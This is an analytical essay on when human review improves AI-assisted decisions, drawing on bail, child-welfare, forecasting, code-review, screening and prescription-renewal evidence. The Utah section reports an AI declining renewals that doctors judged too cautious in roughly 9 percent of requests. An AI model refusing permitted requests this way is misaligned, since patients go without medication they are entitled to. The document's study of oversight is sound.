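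Suppose a judge considers a missed court date three times as bad as a needless detention. She should then release anyone whose chance of missing court is at most 25 percent. But if the program recommends jail and she releases the defendant anyway, a missed court date will also bring her blame, which she considers twice as bad as a needless detention. Her limit falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17 percent. When the program recommends jail, she therefore jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 20 percent, even though release would be better by her original three-to-one weighting.

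This result is theoretical, but Albright's finding that recommendations change judges' decisions in marginal cases is consistent with it. The result implies that a low override rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment, because the judge in the example ignores what she learned in the courtroom in the cases where it should have changed her decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the program give no recommendation in the cases where it is least certain. The judge then has no recommendation to deviate from and can use her own information freely. The radiology experiment supports the same policy for a different reason. Uncertain predictions in that experiment misled people who had no particular reason to fear blame.

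### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate. Since 2016, a program has used the county's records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Workers need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the highest-scoring reports.

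For a time, faulty software miscalculated some of the score's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

The fault works as a natural experiment because it changed the displayed score without changing anything about the family. If two reports both showed a score of 15, but the second should have shown 8, workers who simply followed the score would investigate both equally often, while workers who made their own assessment would investigate the second less often, even though nobody had told them its score was wrong. Researchers can rarely make this comparison because they usually don't know which recommendations were wrong.

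The workers followed the program less often when its score was wrong, so their error-catching rate was higher than their false-override rate. But the study doesn't show that the workers decided better than the program would have over all the cases in which it worked properly.

The fault's errors were also especially easy to detect. Workers could look up much of the family's history themselves and had heard what the caller said, so they could notice when a low score didn't fit a long record of earlier reports. An error may be much harder to catch when the program's data is correct but its prediction is wrong. The workers' success is therefore better evidence for keeping people as a safeguard against malfunctions than for letting them correct ordinary predictions.

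*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) later examined four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed workers. Following the program alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated, and the workers' overrides reduced it to 9 percent. The workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the program's limitations. The effect on the accuracy of predictions was less clear. A county that values a smaller gap could reasonably prefer the workers' decisions even if they predicted removals no better, but it would then be judging them by a goal other than accuracy.

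### Managers who adjust demand forecasts

Companies that sell physical goods provide far more data, because software forecasts sales of each product, planners adjust the forecast, and actual sales later show which forecast was closer. Dietvorst and colleagues cite five studies from 1981 to 1999 to support the claim that people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them worse.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At three of them, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often reduced it. Planners were also too optimistic. Their upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than their downward ones, and more often moved it in the wrong direction.

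The size of an override might matter, as an invented example shows. Software predicts that a supermarket chain will order 1,000 cases of a soft drink next month, and the software's forecasts are usually off by about 100. A planner who raises the forecast to 1,030 because sales feel strong is making a change much smaller than the normal error, and has probably seen a pattern in noise. A planner who raises it to 1,500 probably has specific information, such as that the chain has booked a promotion. If he is right, he prevents an error of about 500 cases.

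Size alone doesn't make an adjustment helpful. In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust a model's forecasts only slightly forecast better in the long run than people who could change them without limit. The participants had no outside information, such as knowledge of a sales promotion, so larger changes just took them further from the model's better forecast. In the supply companies, planners probably needed a reason they could defend to colleagues before making a large change, but could make small ones out of habit. Large adjustments may also look especially good because planners make them when the software is far off, which leaves more room for improvement.

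A later field experiment supports the view that information matters more than size. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6 percent on average, but they increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to learn from. A merchant who knows that a new car model is becoming popular has useful information before it appears in the sales figures. For an established part, the sales figures probably already reflect most of what the merchant knows.

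### What the helpful overrides have in common

When disagreement helped, reviewers mostly had information the machine lacked. The child-welfare workers had a caller's account and the correct records, and the planners probably knew about coming events. The 10 percent of bail judges who beat the program also seem to have benefited from facts it didn't use. The people in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had no such information.

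Private information isn't enough, though, since Meehl's counselors and the weaker bail judges also had some. The difference may be whether the information gives a definite reason to change the answer. A judge who knows that the program has counted another man's arrest knows what is wrong with the recommendation and in which direction. The impression that a defendant seemed evasive might be worth something too, but the judge has no good way to tell how much.

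Given the radiology results, a reviewer could ask before overriding whether the AI has already used the fact that worries her. A judge who wants to jail a defendant because he missed three court dates would be counting them twice if the program's score already includes them, but she wouldn't be double-counting a threat he made in the hallway. To apply this test, she has to know what the program uses, which is easy with a short list of factors and much harder with a large neural network.

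The forecasting results also cast doubt on controlling overrides by limiting their size. A limit of 10 percent would allow all the small adjustments that did harm in the supply companies and block the large ones that helped. A limit makes sense when people have no private information, as in the math-test experiments. But if they do have such information, a company might get better results by requiring a minimum size and a written reason. That would discourage needless small changes, but it could also deter a planner who has a good reason for one.

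The evidence is weakest on feedback. The planners whom Fildes and colleagues studied still made harmful small changes and were too optimistic, even though planners have good chances to learn: they eventually see the actual sales, and a company can compare every adjusted forecast with the original. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw their errors next to the model's for 15 rounds and mostly chose their own forecasts anyway. More specific feedback might work better, such as showing a planner that his adjustments for promotions had reduced errors while his adjustments for "market sentiment" had increased them, but none of these studies tested that.

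A good override can also remove the need for the next one. Once a company enters its promotions into the forecasting software, the planner loses his best reason to change the forecast. If the software's designers add each useful fact as they discover it, reviewers will have less information that the software lacks, and more of their remaining overrides will resemble those in Sele and Chugunova's experiment. But nobody can enter faults like the one in Allegheny County in advance, so catching one requires a person who still forms her own opinion of the case, even after years in which the score has nearly always been right.

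## What review costs, and which cases are worth a person's time

To have a chance of catching a rare fault, a reviewer must form her own opinion in hundreds of cases where the AI turns out to be right. Premise 3 of the argument against review is that this work has drawbacks. The organization has to pay her, and review also delays decisions, limits how many cases the organization can handle, and takes attention away from cases where it would do more good.

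### Four costs

Wages are the easiest cost to calculate. Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour and handles 12 cases an hour, so each review costs $5. Suppose also that, like the bail judge in the earlier example, she catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides one in 20 of its correct recommendations. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, her overrides raise accuracy by 6 percentage points, so each additional correct decision takes about 17 reviews and costs about $83. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, each additional correct decision takes 200 reviews and costs $1,000. Above her crossover point of about 91 percent, her overrides lower accuracy, and her employer still pays $5 for each review.

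Careful review may also become harder to motivate as errors become rarer. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations professor Gérard Cachon argues that workers put less effort into inspection when they are unlikely to find anything. Suppose a worker needs to expect at least $2 for the effort of a careful check, and her employer pays her a bonus for each error she finds. The bonus has to be at least $40 if one case in 20 contains an error, and at least $400 if one in 200 does.

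Delay depends mostly on how close the reviewer is to her capacity. Suppose cases arrive at random and independently of each other, and review times vary randomly around an average of five minutes. (Formally, arrivals follow a Poisson process and review times an exponential distribution.) If she can review μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (μ − λ) hours. With μ = 12, that gives:

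| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time she is busy | Average wait plus review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 11.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

She works at the same speed in every row. The delay grows because cases arrive at random, sometimes in bunches, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog. If cases arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly five minutes, nobody would wait. Keeping reviewers fully occupied therefore saves on wages but tends to lengthen the delay.

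If more than 12 cases an hour keep arriving, the backlog grows without limit, and some cases never get a decision. Suppose 20 arrive each hour and the AI is right in 90 percent of them. Without review, the organization makes 18 right decisions and 2 wrong ones an hour. If a perfect reviewer must approve every decision, it makes 12 right decisions and leaves 8 cases undecided. In this example, even perfect review is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. Error statistics don't show the loss from undecided cases, because they count only decided ones.

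Even a reviewer who keeps up with the caseload can run short of attention. A radiologist who spends the morning confirming that scans are normal has less time for a doubtful scan in the afternoon. The size of this loss depends on how well the organization can tell in advance which cases are doubtful.

### Code review when output triples

Software companies keep detailed records of review. A developer submits each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

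The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The kind of review also changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

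People must have reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, since 68 percent of a much larger total received human review. But most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

Delays rose much as expected from the queue example. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell, but only because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

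Reducing human review did no visible damage. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, and developers weren't disproportionately likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, because reverts don't reveal security holes or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. AI reviewers also checked most of the changes, so the company had replaced much of its human review with cheaper AI review rather than simply removing it.

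Human review of AI-assisted code seems to be limited elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers in open-source projects closed most of their AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organizations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it.

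### Translating half a million lines of code

Sometimes AI produces so much that nobody could review all of it in time. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described using Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner co-founded Bun and works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in the result. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, AI agents working in parallel rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took roughly another 12 hours.

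The project took 11 days under one engineer's supervision. At an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 122 hours a day to read as much code as the original contained in that time. The Rust version is longer, at about a million lines according to Anthropic, and would take about 227 hours a day, which is full-time work for 28 people.

Sumner instead relied on other checks, according to the account quoted by Willison (2026). One was a test suite with a million assertions, each of which checks that the program gives an expected result. The suite didn't depend on the programming language, so it could test whether the new version behaved like the old one. Two adversarial AI reviews also looked for reasons to reject each commit. Sumner spent most of his time reading the agents' output for signs of trouble and getting Claude to change the process when he found any,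 rather than approving each piece of code.

According to Sumner, Anthropic's coding tool has used the Rust version since June 17, and "barely anyone noticed" apart from a faster start on Linux. Willison (2026) found convincing evidence of the Rust version in his own copy of the tool. A few weeks of use can't rule out rare faults, but the translation evidently worked well enough for a widely used product.

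Translating code is an especially favorable case because the old program already defines the right answers. A court has no test that shows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Dropping line-by-line review was reasonable for Bun because Sumner had another way to find errors, so his success is weak evidence that an organization without one can do the same.

### What oversight costs a bank

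Human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, according to a finding by the consulting firm McKinsey. Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, cites the finding in a letter to The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. McKinsey attributes another 20 to 25 percent to tokens (the AI's computing charges).

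The figures come from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, an advice article for business leaders. It names no banks and explains no method, so the figures are better treated as consultants' estimates than as findings. They also leave out fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

Even so, full review might be expensive. McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20 percent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If the cost estimate is based on a similar share, say 15 percent, reviewing every run would raise oversight to about 95 percent of variable costs.

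Review can account for a large share of costs without being wasteful. In McKinsey's illustration, the total cost of opening an account falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even though two to four teams of people still oversee the AI agents. Cheaper AI would raise oversight's share further without making any review more expensive. To decide which reviews to drop, a bank needs to know what each one costs and how much harm it prevents.

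### Sending only some cases to a person

Selective review means sending only some cases to a person, chosen by uncertainty, stakes or random sampling. The bail example shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Suppose the program is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and reports low confidence in 100 of them, which include 30 of its 50 errors. The judge again catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides one in 20 correct recommendations.

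| Program's confidence | Cases | Errors | Errors she catches | Right recommendations she overrides | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 30 | 15 | 3.5 | +11.5 |
| High | 900 | 20 | 10 | 44 | −34 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 47.5 | −22.5 |

If the judge reviews every case, the court makes 22.5 fewer correct decisions than the program alone. If she reviews only the low-confidence cases, it makes 11.5 more than the program alone, and she spends a tenth of the time. So an AI whose overall accuracy is above a reviewer's crossover point may be below it for an identifiable group of cases. The example assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both groups, which may overstate her accuracy on the low-confidence cases if they are also harder for her.

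An organization can account for stakes by applying the earlier formula for the value of review to each kind of case. Pan suggests considering the effect on the customer, the money at risk, whether the bank can reverse the action, and how much uncertainty is involved. By those criteria, a large transfer to a new recipient may deserve a person's judgment, while assembling documents may not.

Removing a few low-value cases can also speed up all the others. In the queue example, reducing arrivals by 13 percent, from 11.5 to 10 an hour, cuts the average delay from two hours to 30 minutes.

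A confidence threshold selects cases for review based only on how likely the AI is to be wrong, while a method called learning to defer also takes into account whether a person is likely to do better. Designers train a system on past cases, using the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer for each, to predict who should handle a new case. The system might leave a blurred scan with the AI if the radiologist couldn't read it either, but send her a scan showing an unusual implant that she would recognize. Some versions choose among several experts and limit how many cases each one gets, as in work by Alves and colleagues cited in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026).

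Amin and colleagues point out that research on learning to defer usually treats the person's information and the AI's as separate, although the two often overlap. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) adds that earlier methods ignore how people react to the way cases are selected for them. A radiologist who knows that she receives only doubtful scans may read them differently from the mix of scans used to train the system.

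### A method for choosing which cases to automate

Agarwal and colleagues propose a simpler method, which they tested in the fact-checking experiment that Moehring described to Krass. The designer first shows people the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true and records how often they classify statements correctly at each probability. The designer then compares this with how often the AI alone would be right.

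The comparison requires the AI to be calibrated, which means that 95 percent of the statements it gives a 95 percent probability are true. Answering "true" to all of them would then be right 95 percent of the time. Suppose people who see that probability are right only 88 percent of the time. The organization should then automate those cases. If the AI gives a probability of 60 percent and people are right 70 percent of the time, people should decide.

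In the second stage of the experiment, each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The method predicted the accuracy of all five to within 1.6 percentage points. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases it was confident about and the uncertain ones went to people, who also saw the AI's probability. This was significantly more accurate than full automation. But people did about as well on the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's probability, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI rather than from having both work on the same case.

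The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still receive a substantial, though much smaller, share of the cases, but accuracy would be only negligibly higher than under full automation. Even a small cost of review would then make full automation the better choice for this task. The participants were untrained people paid to check general statements using a search engine, so the result may not apply to reviewers with private information.

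### Breast screening

Stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening with real patients. It assigned 105,934 women either to standard Swedish practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each examination for risk and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read the examinations at low or intermediate risk, and two read those at high risk.

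*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. That alone would cut readings from 200 to about 110 per 100 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the screen-reading workload fell by 44.2 percent. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, without a significant increase in false positives.

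Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers isn't necessarily better. The trial's final results therefore concern interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, which was its main purpose. Screening with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women.

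These results make a strong case for dropping the second reader from most examinations, but they don't show that a hospital could drop both, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial also can't separate the benefit of choosing which cases get two readers from the benefit of pointing out suspicious areas. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, comes closer to testing AI alone. It found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04.

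AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that radiologists could use the time they save for other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times. That would be the largest benefit in a country with too few radiologists, but the published results don't measure it.

### Errors the AI makes with confidence

Selective review misses the errors that the AI makes with confidence, because people see only the uncertain cases. In the bail example, 20 of the program's 50 errors would take effect without review.

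The gap is more dangerous when the AI's confidence is mistaken. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate an AI using past cases with known answers, and can keep adjusting it as conditions slowly change. These adjustments would come too late for a sudden fault, such as the one that produced false risk scores in Allegheny County. Confidence can also be right on average but wrong for a small group. Suppose a program is 98 percent confident in each of 1,000 cases and right in 980 of them, but all 20 errors are among 40 defendants from a county with incomplete records. The program is right for only half of those defendants.

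In the 900 high-confidence cases in the table, the program is right 44 times as often as it is wrong, so reviewing all of them would help only if the reviewer were more than 44 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. A child-welfare worker who can see that a score contradicts the family's file might be that selective. The judge in the example is only ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, so she would do more harm than good. She might also start approving cases without looking if she almost never found an error.

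An organization can search for confident errors at lower cost by having people decide a random sample of the automated cases again, preferably before they see the AI's answer. This corrects few errors, because most cases are not in the sample, but it shows how common errors are. If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence, so a sample of 300 with no errors suggests a rate below 1 percent.

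Small groups need to be sampled at a higher rate. A random 5 percent of the 1,000 confident cases would include, on average, only two of the 40 defendants from the county with incomplete records, and one error. A court that knows about the incomplete records could quickly review all 40 and continue to sample the rest. But however many cases reviewers sample, they won't find errors they can't recognize on a second look.

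### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has approved a plan to let the health technology company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The plan covers about 190 common drugs, and a licensed provider must have already prescribed the drug to the patient. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as Doctronic follows the safety and privacy rules in its contract (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

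The rules combine several forms of selective review. The AI may not start new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs, which keeps it away from some high-stakes decisions, and it must send uncertain cases to a doctor. A doctor must also review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI can handle that category alone. Fortune (2026) reports that a 10 percent check follows. In Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, health-law professor Michelle Mello instead describes the later check as an after-the-fact review of the next 1,000 patients.

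The pilot began around the start of 2026, and seven months later every renewal still needed a doctor's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the reviewing doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Counting these second reviews, at least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and doctors considered 31 percent of those refusals too cautious.

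By these figures, the AI was too cautious in about 9 percent of all requests, while it recommended a renewal that neither doctor approved in only about 2 percent. That is encouraging, but the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a symptom it never asked about. The state has begun an independent review.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months into the pilot, says the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the program, which it had learned about only after the launch. Utah instead expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment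 expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on.

The threshold of 250 renewals is fairly low for detecting rare harms. If doctors found no serious error among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. If doctors then reviewed 10 percent of the next 10,000 renewals and again found no serious error, that limit would fall to about 0.3 percent. Whether that is safe enough depends on how often doctors make serious errors when they renew the same drugs, and on how many patients now go without medication because they can't reach a doctor in time. Doctronic argues that many people die because of such obstacles, but according to the status page, the state doesn't yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits.

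## Approval without checking, and the loss of reviewers' skill

The doctors who reviewed prescription renewals in Utah agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. They may have checked each request and found most appropriate, but doctors who barely looked could have agreed just as often. As an AI improves, it becomes harder to tell careful reviewers from careless ones, because both agree with it nearly all the time.

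### The reviewer who always agrees

If overrides usually do harm, the safest reviewer is one who always agrees with the AI, but her employer would get the same decisions without her. The argument against review therefore seems to imply that every reviewer is either harmful or useless.

But a reviewer who rarely overrides may still choose the right cases. In a yes-or-no decision, overrides raise accuracy as long as more than half of them are right. Suppose the bail program is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. The judge in the earlier example overrides it about 72 times and is right in only 25 of those cases, so she lowers accuracy. A colleague overrides it 10 times and is right in nine. He or she corrects only 18 percent of the program's errors, but the court makes eight more correct decisions than the program would alone.

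A smaller share of correct overrides can be enough when missing an error is worse than making a false override. In the earlier example, where a missed tumor is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, overriding the program's all-clear improves outcomes on balance if the radiologist is right in more than 1 in 21 of those overrides.

An organization therefore can't judge a reviewer by how often she overrides, and it may not be able to tell whether she is checking. The colleague who overrides 1 percent of recommendations has about a 37 percent chance of overriding none in 100 cases, and her record for those cases would then be identical to that of someone who signs everything unread. To tell them apart, the court has to know what each does when the program is wrong.

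### Why people catch fewer errors when the AI is usually right

One reason reviewers approve AI decisions without checking them is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

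Another reason is that even motivated people struggle to stay attentive while waiting for a rare event. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of automated systems, argued this in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a reviewer who handles 12 cases an hour sees an error about every 25 minutes. At 95 percent accuracy, she sees one about every 100 minutes, and at 99 percent, about one every eight hours.

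Bainbridge also thought that people lose skills they no longer use. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* quotes her line that an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine "may now be an inexperienced one". Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to handle emergencies, but handling emergencies takes the skill that the routine work used to maintain.

Language models may add to the problem because they write fluently even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. There is better evidence that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education. A judge can compare a risk score with a short list of facts, but checking a page of medical reasoning may take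 a doctor as long as writing it. The review also notes that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

An experiment with recruiters is the best-known evidence that people pay less attention when the AI is better. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and decide whom to interview for a software job. He told them to consider only mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could check each decision against the person's math score.

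Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75, 85 or 100 percent of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. After 12 practice résumés with feedback, they reviewed 32 more without it and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results for the imperfect AIs, excluding recruiters who failed an attention check, were:

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
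|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per résumé | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |

Collins pointed out that, on these figures, recruiters who used the better AI were less accurate than the AI alone. They were right only 74 percent of the time, while the AI was right 85 percent of the time. The paper's results support that reading, although Dell'Acqua focuses on comparing the two AIs.

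The table also allows a rough estimate of how well recruiters chose their overrides. With the better AI, they caught about 52 percent of its errors and overrode about 22 percent of its correct recommendations. With the weaker AI, the figures were about 95 and 31 percent. Recruiters therefore seem to have caught a much smaller share of errors when the AI was better. But 95 percent is surprisingly high, since recruiters working alone were right only 72 percent of the time. The weaker AI's errors may have been easier to spot, or the published regression estimates may not fit together exactly.

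Dell'Acqua explains the difference in attention with a model in which a recruiter can either accept the AI's recommendation or make an effort and find the right answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort subtracts 0.2. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, accepting its advice is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 0.8, so she checks and is always right. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, accepting is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and her accuracy falls from 100 to 85 percent. Her choice is sensible given her own incentives, but her employer gets worse decisions from a better AI. In the full model, the AI's confidence varies between candidates, so a better AI means that she checks fewer of them.

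In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer, but these recruiters didn't always find it. With the better AI, they gained about 8 percentage points by catching errors and lost about 18 by overriding correct recommendations. A recruiter who followed every recommendation without checking would have been right 85 percent of the time.

The evidence that the better AI made recruiters less attentive is also mixed. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each résumé as those without AI, while those with the weaker AI spent 50% longer, so it was the weaker AI that changed behavior. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the experiment's results "clear and striking" and says recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed those with the better one. But the difference in accuracy was 1 percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).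 The difference between the groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence.

Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that recruiters read in the instructions that the better AI had made "a few" mistakes and the weaker one "some", so they may have reacted to the wording instead of the accuracy figures.

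### Physicians who saw wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of what happens when a language model gives physicians wrong advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

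The physicians who saw the flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so this kind of training evidently doesn't prevent the problem. It is unknown whether the training reduces the problem, because the study had no untrained group.

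Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, and the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger bias. That interpretation is open to dispute because the trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. If the whole 14-point average gap came from the three faulty cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. Suppose that, without any AI, they would have scored 10 points lower on these cases than with correct advice. Then the wrong advice lowered their scores by only 18 points, and the other 10 points came from not having correct advice.

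A doctor can also follow wrong advice without automation bias, which involves disregarding evidence that the AI is wrong. A doctor who is unsure and knows that the AI is usually right may reasonably follow its advice in a case where it happens to be wrong.

Other experiments suggest that wrong advice does cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations significantly lowered accuracy. In another study, described by Dovetail, a deliberately biased diagnostic AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points even when it explained its answers.

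These experiments measure how people respond to an error, but the average loss in practice also depends on how common errors are. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases. If an AI made errors like these in one case out of 20, a 28-point loss on that case would lower the average score by only 1.4 points, and correct advice in the other 19 could easily outweigh that. The trial is a good reason not to count on physicians to catch an AI's errors, but it doesn't show that they would do better without the AI.

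### Endoscopists without their AI

Reviewers may take much longer to recover lost skill than lost attention. The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish centers that introduced an AI at the end of 2021 to point out polyps during colonoscopies. According to The Hospitalist, the centers then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without the AI. Researchers could therefore see how well doctors who had become used to the AI performed without it.

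Researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The share was 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward in colonoscopies done without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies and 19 endoscopists. If patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, doctors missed them in about 6 more patients out of every 100.

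Random assignment makes it unlikely that the centers saved the AI for certain kinds of patients, but it doesn't help with the main comparison, which is between two periods. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. Detection rates fell more in centers that had started with higher rates, which surprised the researchers because they had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. This difference could be partly a statistical effect, since a center with an unusually good rate in one period will tend to have a more ordinary one in the next.

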